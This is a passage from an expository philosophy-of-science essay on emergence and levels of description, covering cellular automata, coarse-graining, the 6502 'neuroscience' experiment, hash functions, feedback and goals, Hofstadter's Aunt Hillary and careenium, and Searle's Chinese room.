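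The rules are the same everywhere on the grid, so the glider must move the same way over the next four generations. After 400 generations it will be 100 cells down and 100 to the right of where it started. To find it at generation 402, we take its shape and position at generation 2 and move it by the same amount. We get these results by dividing 400 by 4, while a program that applied the rules to every cell of a 200-by-200 grid would need 16 million cell updates to reach generation 400.

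The rules include nothing about gliders or movement. No cell moves, and after eight generations none of the five original cells is alive. But the pattern continues, much as a wave travels across a lake while the water mostly goes up and down.

The shortcut works only if nothing interferes with the glider. Under the rules, a cell affects only its neighbours, so an influence can spread by at most one cell per generation. In 400 generations the glider moves 100 cells, and an influence from elsewhere can travel up to 400. If every other live cell is well over 500 cells away, the prediction is certain. If some are closer, it may still be right, but we have to check.

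When a glider hits something, the division no longer gives the answer. Two gliders that collide may both vanish, leave a block behind or produce a larger mess. The result depends on how they are lined up and which of its four shapes each is in. To find out, we have to go back to the cells and apply the rules until the pattern settles.

We only have to do this once for each kind of collision, because the same arrangement always gives the same result. Enthusiasts have catalogued many of these collisions. For example, a small pattern called an eater destroys a glider that hits it at the right place and then recovers its own shape. Someone who knows this can predict the outcome without looking at the cells, so the higher-level description now covers some collisions too.

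A small change can still ruin the glider. If we move the top-right live cell of the generation 1 glider one place to the left, we get a pattern called the R-pentomino. It also has five live cells, but it changes for 1,103 generations before settling into 116 live cells, including six gliders. This would be hard to guess from the starting pattern, and the usual way to find out is to run it. Mark Bedau based his definition of weak emergence on cases of this kind.

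People have built a computer's logic circuits in the Game of Life by using streams of gliders as bits, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0, and arranging their collisions. With a large enough grid, the game can run any program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so no general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the live cells will eventually die out.

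## Why change the level of description if the parts settle everything?

The starting pattern and the two rules of the Game of Life determine everything that happens on the grid, yet talking about gliders was useful. Many scientists and philosophers claim more generally that, for some systems and questions, a coarser description lets us predict or explain things that we couldn't in practice predict or explain from a complete description of the parts. This claim is about the usefulness of descriptions, so it doesn't require strong emergence.

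People defend changing the level of description on three grounds: the lower-level calculation is too long, the higher-level explanation covers more cases, and some laws need words that the lower level lacks. Each ground can hold without the others.

### Long calculations, square pegs and missing words

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Storing their positions and velocities on a computer would take more than a trillion terabytes. Any prediction from that data would be worthless within a millionth of a second, because each molecule collides billions of times a second and each collision amplifies small errors. An engineer with a pressure gauge can predict the air's behaviour much better. But the difficulty of the calculation only gives us a reason to want a shortcut, and doesn't show that one exists.

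Hilary Putnam's essay "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975) gives an example that would support using higher levels of description even if calculating from the parts took no effort. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. A cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, passes through the square hole but not the round one. This is because the peg and the board are rigid, and each face of the peg measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. We could also start from the position and velocity of every particle and calculate what happens in each attempt to push the peg through. Putnam thought this was either no explanation or a terrible one, because it buries the few facts that matter among countless others.

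The geometric explanation also works for pegs made of steel or plastic, while we would have to redo the particle calculation for each material. We can also see from the geometric explanation when it might fail, since a soft rubber peg might squeeze through. Jerry Fodor appealed to the same kind of generality to defend sciences such as economics. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that our preference for a general or a detailed explanation depends on our interests, so neither is better in itself. That seems right, but the pegs all get stuck for the same reason whatever our interests are.

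The gas law illustrates the point about words. In the units used earlier, it is PV = NT. Nobody can state the law in terms of single molecules' positions and velocities until somebody has defined P and T. After that, it follows from mechanics in a few lines:

1. In a cubic box with sides of length L, a molecule of mass m moves towards one wall at speed u. It hits that wall once in every 2L/u seconds.
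2. Each bounce changes its momentum by 2mu, so its average push on the wall is 2mu divided by 2L/u, or mu²/L.
3. We define pressure as the total push divided by the area of the wall, L². With N molecules, P = Nm⟨u²⟩/L³.
4. The molecules have no preferred direction, so ⟨u²⟩ is a third of the mean squared speed ⟨v²⟩. Since T is m⟨v²⟩/3 and V is L³, we get PV = NT.

(This ignores the size of the molecules and the forces between them, so it is only approximately true of air.)

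A reductionist can fairly say that defining a term is easy and adds no facts. "Pressure", for example, abbreviates a long expression about molecules. But finding out which expressions are worth abbreviating is difficult, because hardly any of them appear in a simple law.

### Why one level can often ignore another

Herbert Simon offered an explanation in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions are strong within its modules and weak but not zero between them. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions between cubicles in the same room let a lot through.

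Suppose one room has cubicles at 30 and 10 degrees, and the next has cubicles at 12 and 4. Differences within a room halve every ten minutes, and the difference between the rooms' averages halves every day. After an hour, the cubicles in the first room differ by only 0.3 degrees, while the rooms still differ by nearly 12. After a day, the rooms are at 17 and 11 degrees. Someone who knew only the two starting averages, 20 and 8, could have predicted this. Each room behaves almost independently of the other in the short run, and is affected only by the other's average temperature in the long run.

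In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter connects Simon's idea with the "sealing-off" of one science from another. It takes millions of electronvolts to pull a proton out of a typical nucleus, but only a few to break a chemical bond. Chemical reactions therefore leave nuclei intact, and a chemist can usually treat a nucleus as a lump with a charge and a mass. The separation isn't complete, because replacing hydrogen with deuterium, which has an extra neutron, can make some reactions about seven times slower. But chemists can account for this by changing the mass they use for the nucleus, without learning what holds it together.

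Simon also used a parable to argue that nearly decomposable systems should be common. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and whenever a customer interrupts, the unfinished piece falls apart. One builds each watch as a single assembly, and the other makes stable units of ten parts, then joins these in tens. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption as each part is added, the first watchmaker needs about 2,000 times as many steps per watch (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000). He thought evolution would favour stable units for the same reason. This is plausible for cells and organs, but we can't infer from the parable how weak the links between units will be in any particular system.

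### The usual price is certainty

According to Hofstadter, a drawback of coarser descriptions is that they usually predict only probabilities. We understand our friends without thinking about their cells, but we often guess wrong about what they will do.

A less detailed description can leave the future uncertain even when the rules involve no chance. Suppose we know only that three cells on the Game of Life grid are live. If they are in a row, the next generation will have three live cells. If they form an L, it will have four, and if they are far apart, it will have none. Each arrangement has one definite future, but arrangements with the same number of live cells can have different futures, so from the number alone we can only say how often each result occurs.

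A higher-level description doesn't always lose accuracy. A cash register adds exactly until the total overflows, and in a gas, averaging makes departures from the expected behavior too improbable for anyone to notice.

### Do we have to run it to find out?

In "Weak Emergence" (1997), Mark Bedau called a property of the whole weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules for the parts and their starting conditions, but only by simulating the system one step at a time. The R-pentomino's final count of 116 live cells seems to qualify, but the position of an undisturbed glider does not, because simple arithmetic gives it. This definition is narrower than "hard to derive", and Bedau meant it to depend on which derivations exist, not on how good anyone is at finding them.

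The definition is awkward to apply to a single case. Now that someone has run the R-pentomino, a program can print "116" without simulating anything. A better question is whether some general method beats simulation for a whole family of starting patterns, and proofs that no such method exists are rare.

A system is *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its state after a million steps much faster than running it for a million steps. In the 1980s, Stephen Wolfram suggested that nature is full of such systems, and that this is why physicists find complex systems so hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, pointed out that this explanation assumes we want the complete state, which we seldom do.

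They tested the point on the simplest cellular automata, which are like the Game of Life but have only a single row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. In Wolfram's numbering, rule 146 makes a cell black if all three cells are black, or if only the left one or only the right one is black. Otherwise the cell becomes white. The resulting pattern looks random.

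Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, describe the method in more detail:

1. Group the cells into blocks of N.
2. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, work out what the middle block will be after N steps.
3. Choose a coarse-graining that gives some different blocks the same label.
4. Check that the three labels always settle the middle block's next label. If they ever don't, reject the coarse-graining and try another.

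A coarse-graining that passes is exactly closed. Running the automaton and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then running the coarser automaton.

Blocks of three cells work for rule 146 if we label a block "black" when all its cells are black and "white" otherwise. A block is black after three steps only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Three black cells in a row can come only from five, because the other patterns that produce a black cell can't overlap to produce three in a row. Those five can come only from seven, and the seven only from nine. So a run of 301 black cells shrinks to 101 after 100 steps, whatever the cells around it do.

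Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They suspected that larger blocks would work for these too, but lacked the computing power to check. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched for coarse-grainings from one of the 256 rules to another, using blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones, but none for the 16. Nobody has proved that these rules have no coarse-graining.

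The count of 240 sounds more impressive than it is, because some of the successes tell us very little.

| Rule | Block size | What the coarse description keeps | What we can predict with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 2 | Whether a stretch of road holds no cars, one or two | Where traffic flows and where it jams |
| 146 | 3 | Whether a block is all black | How long black runs shrink |
| 110 | 5 | Whether a block is 01010 (1 is black) | That this pattern never appears after the start |
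| 110 | 6 | All but one of the distinctions among 64 blocks | Nearly everything, with hardly any saving |

Rule 110 matters most for Wolfram's idea, because with a suitable starting row it can run any program. Israeli and Goldenfeld call its five-cell coarse-graining trivial, and 32 of Song and Grochow's 56 discoveries are of the same kind. Even the coarse-graining for rule 146 soon stops being informative. If we colour a million cells black or white at random, the longest run of black cells will probably be about 20 cells long, so after about ten steps the coarse description is permanently white, while the underlying cells go on changing.

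Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a better example in a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate any other cellular automaton. The design leaves part of the rule table undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with "no change". One coarse version has four states and never changes. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure and omits everything more complicated. This coarse version makes a real prediction about a system with no general shortcut, though the prediction depends on how the gaps were filled.

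So Wolfram may be right that many systems have no shortcut to their complete future, but we can still predict some interesting things about them. Bedau's definition of weak emergence applies to particular properties of a system. In rule 146, the length of a long black run isn't weakly emergent, but the colour of a particular cell may be.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also ask whether the choice of a coarse description is subjective. They answer that the system determines which descriptions work, and we choose among those. Researchers have proposed numerical measures for comparing levels, which are more useful when the levels match only approximately.

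### A microprocessor in the neuroscience laboratory

Searching through blocks of cells is feasible when there are only 256 rules, but finding the right level in a brain is harder. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the usual methods on a system whose levels we already know. They chose the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as three behaviours of an animal.

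Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording "lesioned" each transistor in turn by leaving it permanently switched on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. They report that 1,560 of these lesions stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one and 1,565 stopped none. (The figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

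The 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program might use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them are "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The games presumably differed in which operations they needed to start.

Other methods also gave results that looked like neuroscience:

- An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.
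- Some transistors switched more often at particular brightnesses of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five examples shown had anything directly to do with its brightness.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, which were by-products of the computation.
- A test of which regions help to predict others correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.
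- A method that summarises all the transistors with six signals picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory.

Some of these findings are true, but none of them explains a processor the way an engineering student learns it. A processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to a circuit that adds or compares them, stores the result and fetches the next instruction. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording already had perfect data about the lowest level, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

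They admit that the test was in some ways unfair. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied only the games starting up. They also did not control which instructions the chip ran. If the chip had only done addition, the lesions might have revealed the adder. A brain also differs from a processor in many ways, such as how noisy it is and how well it recovers from damage.

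Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had already raised the general worry. In it, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, and discovers that a working display requires an undamaged video card. This finding is true, and it is more useful than finding a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" because a video card does have one function, but it doesn't explain how the card works.

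Later researchers tried to improve on the methods. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, took up the criticism that damaging one part at a time gives misleading results. They evolved a small network that scored 337 points on average at *Space Invaders*, compared with 148 for random moves. Among the single connections they removed, the most damaging loss was a loop from one neuron back to itself. But removing that whole neuron, loop included, did hardly any harm. (Perhaps a neuron that sends the wrong signals is worse than one that sends none.)

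They then removed the elements in 1,000 random orders and averaged how much the score changed when each one was removed. By this measure, the same neuron was the most important in the network. This is good evidence that lesions in combination can reveal what single lesions miss, at least in a network this small. But the method ranks parts, and someone could rank the 6502's transistors perfectly without knowing that the chip contains an adder.

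*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that reverse-engineering a system means compressing it into a short description that still captures what matters about it. A stored simulation of the whole system doesn't count as success. This definition fits the 6502 well, since Jonas and Kording had such a simulation from the beginning.

### A system with no helpful level

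Engineers sometimes want a system that nobody can simplify. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, which people use to check that nobody has altered the file. One such function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. If we change one bit of the file, about half of those bits will change, usually between 112 and 144, and the only known way to find out which ones is to run the function.

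SHA-256 repeats simple steps for 64 rounds on each chunk of the file, shifting bits around, combining them and adding 32-bit numbers. The additions wrap around, as in the faulty binary search, but here the designers want them to. After enough rounds, every output bit depends on every input bit, so the system has no weakly connected modules and no irrelevant details to ignore. Knowing that two files are nearly the same, or that both are in English, doesn't help predict how their hashes will differ. The output will contain roughly 128 ones, but this is true of almost any file, so we can't learn anything about a particular file from that count.

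A hash function such as SHA-256 is the reverse of the gas. The lower-level calculation is easy, since a computer can hash a short file in about a millionth of a second, but no coarser description seems to predict the result. We can't be certain that no such description exists, because cryptographers rely on years of failed attacks and not on a proof. MD5, an older hash function, turned out to have exploitable structure, and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed how to find two inputs with the same hash. Programmers can still describe SHA-256 at a higher level by saying what it is for, but that description doesn't predict any of the output.

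### Is this only about human limits?

Someone with unlimited memory and computing power could predict the gas, the peg and the 6502 from their particles, but this doesn't show that higher levels of description are only a convenience for slow thinkers like us. Dennett imagined Martians with roughly this ability and asked what they would miss about people.

When calculating from the parts would take a long time, we need higher-level descriptions mostly because our computing power is limited. A being that could compute anything instantly wouldn't need a pressure gauge, and it could define new terms like "pressure" whenever it liked. But these limits aren't specific to humans, because any computer people could build also has finite memory and takes time to run.

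The generality of a higher-level description doesn't depend on how much anyone can calculate. Even for the unlimited being, the pegs of wood, steel and plastic would all get stuck, and changing one atom would make no difference. In rule 146, a row of three black cells could still come only from a row of five. These are facts about which differences between microstates matter to the outcome, and a prediction for a single microstate doesn't include them. The unlimited being could discover them by comparing many cases, but it would then have discovered the higher-level description. The parts do settle these facts, so the facts don't support strong emergence.

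The claim therefore holds for systems in which many microstates lead to the same outcome, for the outcome we are asking about. This is true of gases and working computers for a wide range of questions, and of rule 146 for its long black runs. As far as anyone knows, the claim fails for the output of a good hash function. The success of everyday predictions about people suggests that brains have useful higher levels of description, but the 6502 experiment suggests that we may not find them just by recording more of the parts.

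## How could wants and tendencies arise from parts that have none?

The easiest tendencies to explain are those that no part of the system stores. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, two programmers tell Hofstadter that their operating system runs well until it has about 35 users, then becomes too slow to be worth using. Hofstadter jokes that they should find where the number 35 is stored and change it to 60, but it isn't stored anywhere in the system.

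Hofstadter doesn't say what causes the slowdown, but *thrashing* is a likely candidate. An operating system can offer programs more memory than the machine has by keeping some blocks of data, called pages, on a disk until a program needs them. According to the University of Auckland's *Thrashing*, this can fail catastrophically when the pages that programs are using no longer fit in memory. If memory holds 1,050 pages and each user's program keeps returning to 30 pages of its own, memory has room for 35 users but not 36.

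A system's behavior can change very suddenly. Suppose a program uses five pages, A to E, in a repeating cycle. If memory has room for all five, the program never waits for the disk once they are loaded. If there is room for only four, the system has to remove a page to load another, and suppose it always removes the one that has gone unused longest. To load E it removes A, which the program needs next. To load A it removes B, and so on, so every request goes to the disk. If memory responds in a millionth of a second and the disk in a hundredth, each request takes 10,000 times as long. Denning (1968), in *Thrashing*, attributed the problem mainly to the time it takes to fetch a page, not to badly behaved programs.

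Someone who knew all this could predict the number 35 and raise it by buying more memory. If the system instead had an official limit of 35 users, the number would be stored in a file that an administrator could edit.

Hofstadter compares the 35 users to a sprinter's time of 9.3 seconds for 100 yards. The sprinter can repeat the time quite reliably, but it depends on reaction time, muscles and many other things, and it isn't stored anywhere in the body.

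Even something that looks like an opinion can arise this way. In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls a chess programmer saying that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained nothing that meant "I should get my queen out early".

Dennett doesn't explain where the tendency came from, but it's easy to invent a program that would have it. Suppose the program scores a position higher when it has more moves to choose from. After both players have advanced the king's pawn two squares, White has 29 possible moves. Bringing the queen out to h5 would raise this to 39 (ignoring Black's reply). Most good players would bring a knight out to f3 instead, which would lower it to 27. The programmer's rule only counts moves, but it gives the program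 a tendency to bring its queen out early.

### Steering by error

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that much purposeful behaviour corrects itself through *negative feedback*. The system's distance from its goal controls what it does next, in a way that normally reduces the distance. One of their examples is a torpedo that homes in on a ship. They contrasted this with a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct its aim. The chess program's habit doesn't correct itself either if something gets in its way.

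For example, suppose a ship is 8 degrees off course and its autopilot corrects the heading by k times the error. The remaining error is (1 − k) times the old one.

| k | Error after each correction, in degrees |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |

With k = 1.5 the ship overshoots but settles down, while with k = 2.5 each correction leaves it further off course. Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought that something similar happens to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When these patients try to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings further and further to each side until the water spills.

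Feedback removes one old puzzle about purpose, which is how a future event could affect the present. A sound-guided torpedo turns toward a ship because of the sound reaching it now, so the later hit doesn't have to cause the turn.

It's less clear which systems have feedback. Hofstadter describes a football rolling down a gutter with a U-shaped cross-section. The ball rolls up one side, then the other, and gradually settles along the middle. He thinks it's a judgement call whether the ball is seeking the middle. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could say that it isn't, because they counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplies its own energy, and gravity moves the ball. But that would also rule out the float valve in a toilet cistern, which uses mains pressure to restore the water to the same level after every flush. Most people would call the valve a clear case of feedback.

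### A walker that finds food

A system can also find its goal without measuring the goal's distance or direction. For example, suppose a walker moves along a line where food increases in one direction ("up"). After each step, it turns with probability 0.2 if the food has increased and 0.4 if it has decreased. Each turn picks one of the two directions at random, so on average half of the turns leave the walker's direction unchanged.

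If the chance of turning after each step is p, the average run between turns is 1/p steps. Runs up average 5 steps and runs down average 2.5. Each turn is equally likely to send the walker up or down, so there are about as many runs up as down. Together, a run up and a run down take 7.5 steps on average and leave the walker 2.5 steps higher, so it drifts up at one third of its running speed.

| Chance of turning if food increases | Chance of turning if food decreases | Average run up | Average run down | Drift, as a share of running speed |
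|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 steps | 2.5 steps | One third, towards food |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 steps | 3.3 steps | None |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 steps | 5 steps | One third, away from food |

If the food is richest at one point and declines on both sides, the walker in the first row keeps running past this point and coming back. In the long run its average distance from the point is 8.5 steps. If someone moves the food, the walker drifts after it.

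No part of the walker represents food as a goal. The walker has to store its last reading long enough to compare it with the present one, and the rest is a rule about how often to turn. Someone who takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance, and treats the walker as wanting food, can usually predict where it will end up, but this prediction leaves out how the parts work.

Bacteria such as *E. coli* swim for longer before turning when the concentration of a chemical that attracts them is rising. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler reported that they swim towards some chemicals they cannot use as food. This makes sense if the bacteria respond to whatever binds to their receptors, and if the chemicals that bind are usually found with food in nature.

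The walker cannot look for food that isn't there, but a person can spend an hour searching the house for a key that has fallen into a river. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that such cases are a problem for Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who defined a goal as a relation to some other object or event. If the key isn't in the house, feedback cannot guide the person closer to it there. The natural solution is that the person has a *represented goal*, an internal state that stands for the outcome and guides behaviour even when the outcome is absent or impossible. We then have to explain how parts that represent nothing could make up such a state.

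### Aunt Hillary

Hofstadter's first model of this is "Ant Fugue", a dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. An Anteater tells his friends about Aunt Hillary, an ant colony with whom he has conversations, although her ants are as stupid as ants can be. He draws trails in damp soil with a stick and watches the ants follow them. The ants then form new trails, which he reads as her reply. (Real ants can choose a branch of a bridge together, but nobody has had a conversation with a colony.)

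The Anteater describes the colony at several levels:

- *Ants* of various specialised kinds wander about and react to their neighbours.
- *Teams* form where enough ants come together. A group that is too small soon breaks up.
- *Signals* are teams that travel through the colony and break up where it lacks the kinds of ants they contain.
- *Symbols* are larger groupings made up of teams and signals that come and go. A symbol can set off other symbols, whereas a printed word just waits for a reader.

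A signal does not have to know where it is going. The Anteater explains that an ant in a signal meanders until it feels like stopping, and that its teammates usually feel the same way at about the same time. Suppose builder ants tend to stop where they meet few other builders. They will then collect where builders are scarce, although none of them has searched for a shortage. As with the walker, a rule about when to change behaviour has the same effect as a rule about where to go.

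The colony's knowledge consists of how the various kinds of ants are distributed. When the Anteater arrives, the ants nearest him panic and run around differently, and this spreads until the distribution has changed throughout the colony. On the Anteater's account, that change is how the colony, Aunt Hillary, learns that he is there. She is delighted to see him even though her ants tend to flee from him and he eats some of them, so a whole's wants need not resemble the tendencies of its parts.

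Aunt Hillary's ants once belonged to another colony, Johant Sebastiant Fermant, until a flood scattered them. All of the ants survived and later regrouped. Only their organisation had changed, but the new colony had a different character and none of the old one's memories.

"Ant Fugue" illustrates what it might mean for a colony to want something that its ants don't, but a story can't show that ants or neurons could really be organised this way. In particular, Hofstadter doesn't explain in the dialogue how a symbol would come to stand for an anteater rather than, say, a heavy footstep.

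### The careenium

Hofstadter's second model uses tiny marbles instead of ants. He imagined it in *Who shoves whom around inside the careenium?* (1982) and later described it again at greater length. A vast number of marbles race about on a frictionless table. They are magnetic, so those that meet at low speed can stick together in clusters. A cluster may contain a million marbles, and it constantly loses some at its edge and gains others. Hofstadter calls the marbles "simms" (for "small interacting marbles, magnetic") and the clusters "simmballs".

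The walls of the table bend slightly when something touches them or a breeze blows. This changes how the marbles bounce, which slowly moves the nearby clusters. One cluster might always respond to breezes and another to sharp blows. Someone who knew these connections could tell from the arrangement of the clusters what had happened outside.

In a speeded-up film taken from far away, the marbles blur into a grey background and the clusters seem to respond only to each other. Hofstadter asks us to imagine that one cluster sets off another in a way that fits what they stand for, as the thought of rain might lead to the thought of an umbrella. Philosophers still dispute whether the clusters also push the marbles around, or whether only the marbles push the clusters.

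The careenium adds a useful idea to the ant colony example. Large clusters of marbles change slowly, so a brief outside event can leave a trace that lasts much longer than any single collision. The system therefore has a kind of memory, although its parts have none. But Hofstadter assumes that the clusters respond to the right events and trigger each other in sensible ways. Most arrangements of sticky marbles would do neither, and he relies on evolution to produce the ones that do.

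### Taking a want apart

We can also start with an ability and explain it through simpler parts. But we risk explaining how a person recognises a face by placing a smaller person inside the head who recognises it, and then having to explain the smaller person. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett replied that this regress ends if each stage divides the work among agents less clever than the one they replace. The last agents only have to answer yes or no, and a machine can do that.

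Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, sets out an example by the philosopher William Lycan, who developed Dennett's idea. In this made-up account, recognising a face takes the following agents:

1. A locator determines whether the face is in profile or seen from the front.
2. An analyser encodes its features.
3. A librarian compares the code with stored records and finds a name.
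4. A public relations officer passes the name to the routines that control speech.

The analyser consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which records each square as 0 or 1. The scanner needs only a light meter, which uses light-sensitive chemicals, and a way of reporting the result. It would be odd to say that the chemicals are trying to recognise anyone. Lycan concludes that purpose comes in degrees and fades at lower levels.

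Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, broke a want into simpler parts in the same way. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), a child wants to build a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on three others: Begin picks a place, Add adds a block to the top, and End tests whether the tower is high enough. Add relies on agents that find a block, pick it up and put it down. Builder itself only switches agents on and off, and the closest thing to a stored goal is End's test.

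Another agent, Wrecker, knocks towers down. Builder and Wrecker both work under an agent called Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. If Builder and Wrecker conflict for too long, Play loses influence and one of its rivals may take over. The child's parents would say that she has lost interest in the blocks, but none of the agents can get bored.

In an earlier essay, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) noted how little of this work people notice. To change direction while walking, we first tip the body towards the inside of the turn, so that we begin to fall, and then catch ourselves with the next step. We are aware only of intending to go that way. Minsky also doubted that there is a self deep in the mind with clear wishes of its own. If he was right, a question such as "Does the child really want the tower?" may have no definite answer when Builder and Wrecker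 are evenly matched.

Johnson objects that Lycan treats the step from agents to neurons as another decomposition. We can divide a librarian's job into smaller jobs on paper, but finding the cells that do those jobs means identifying one thing with another. Johnson compares this with genetics. A cell is made of molecules, but a carrier of hereditary information is a stretch of DNA under another description, not something made of DNA. No one has found a physical face recogniser in the brain the way anatomists found the heart.

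The objection is good, but it doesn't bring back the regress. It shows that a chart of agents is only a hypothesis about the brain. An engineer can point to the adder in a 6502 processor, but not to a single part responsible for *Donkey Kong*. Lycan's librarian could likewise be a distinct part of the brain, or there could be no single part that does the librarian's job.

### Wants in connection strengths

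In *The Emergent Mind* (2025), the psychologists Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland describe simple parts that are much closer to real ones. They explain thought through networks of neurons, or of artificial units that work in a roughly similar way. On KQED, a San Francisco radio station, McClelland compared such units to ants. *The Science of Emergence*, their summary of the book, emphasizes how the parts interact, since we may learn little about the whole from the parts alone.

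Suri and McClelland's central proposal is that thinking comes from "components that themselves cannot think". This quotation appears in Science and Culture Today, whose publisher, the Discovery Institute, promotes intelligent design and opposes the book's view of the mind, but the passages quoted there are clear enough. Suri and McClelland also hold that an experience changes the strengths of connections rather than storing a copy of the activity itself, and that networks often behave as if they were following rules "without actually using these rules".

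A toy network can show how a goal might work on this view. It has three units, called "drink", "hold" and "reach", each either on or off. A unit is on if its connections sent it a total of at least 1 at the previous step.

- A dry mouth sends 1 to "drink".
- "Drink" and "hold" send 1 to each other.
- "Drink" sends 0.5 to "reach", and the sight of a glass sends another 0.5.
- Swallowing water sends −2 to both "drink" and "hold".

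If the dry-mouth signal lasts for two steps, "drink" and "hold" both come on and then keep each other on. With no glass in sight, "reach" gets only 0.5 and stays off. If a glass appears 50 steps later, "reach" comes on, and once the water goes down, "drink" and "hold" switch off. The network kept its goal active while there was nothing to respond to, which the walker couldn't do. If we cut either connection between "drink" and "hold", the goal disappears soon after the dry-mouth signal.

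Now suppose the sight of a glass at first sends only 0.3, so the total is 0.8 and the network doesn't reach. If the arm sometimes moves by chance, and each successful drink adds 0.1 to this connection, after two drinks the total is 1 and the network will reach for every glass it sees when thirsty. An observer could sum this up as the rule "When thirsty, reach for glasses," although the network contains only connection strengths.

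"Drink" counts as a represented goal because of what switches it on, what it leads to and what switches it off, not because of the units' names. One could reasonably require more of a goal, such as a choice between different ways of getting a drink. That would take more units, for example one for walking to a tap when no glass is in sight, but not a new kind of part.

McClelland had offered evidence for rule-like behaviour without rules long before the book. In 1986 he and David Rumelhart trained a network on English verbs and their past tenses. It learned to add "-ed" to many verbs it hadn't been trained on, and for a while it also added "-ed" to irregular verbs, as children do when they say "goed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued in 1988 that this phase resulted largely from the order in which the researchers presented the verbs. They also pointed to mistakes that no child makes, such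 as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". So the experiment showed that connection strengths can produce behaviour that looks rule-governed, but it's weaker evidence that children learn the past tense this way.

### Does anyone in the room understand Chinese?

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published an argument that no arrangement of symbol-handling parts is enough for understanding. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Since he doesn't understand Chinese, Searle argued, no computer understands it merely by running a program.

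The argument applies to wants too. If an answer from the room means "I would like some tea", the man inside may not want any tea, and he doesn't know that the answer is about tea.

According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, his notes and all the characters, and the whole system is what understands. If the accounts above are right, we should expect a whole to have abilities that its parts lack. No single ant in Aunt Hillary's colony would know that she was having a conversation, and the "drink" unit can't reach for a glass.

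Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that his brain would now support two systems with different knowledge and wants. If we asked the man in English whether he would like tea, he might say no, while his memorised rules produced a request in Chinese for tea. He wouldn't be aware of understanding Chinese, but that doesn't settle the matter because, as Minsky stressed, people have very little insight into how their own minds work.

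Hofstadter and Dennett objected in *The Mind's I* (1981) that Searle's Chinese room story makes us picture a system that is far too small. If an answer took a trillion steps and the man in the room did one every second, he would need about 32,000 years. We may have no reliable intuitions about such a process. But Searle could fairly reply that even if we misjudge the speed, that doesn't prove the system understands.

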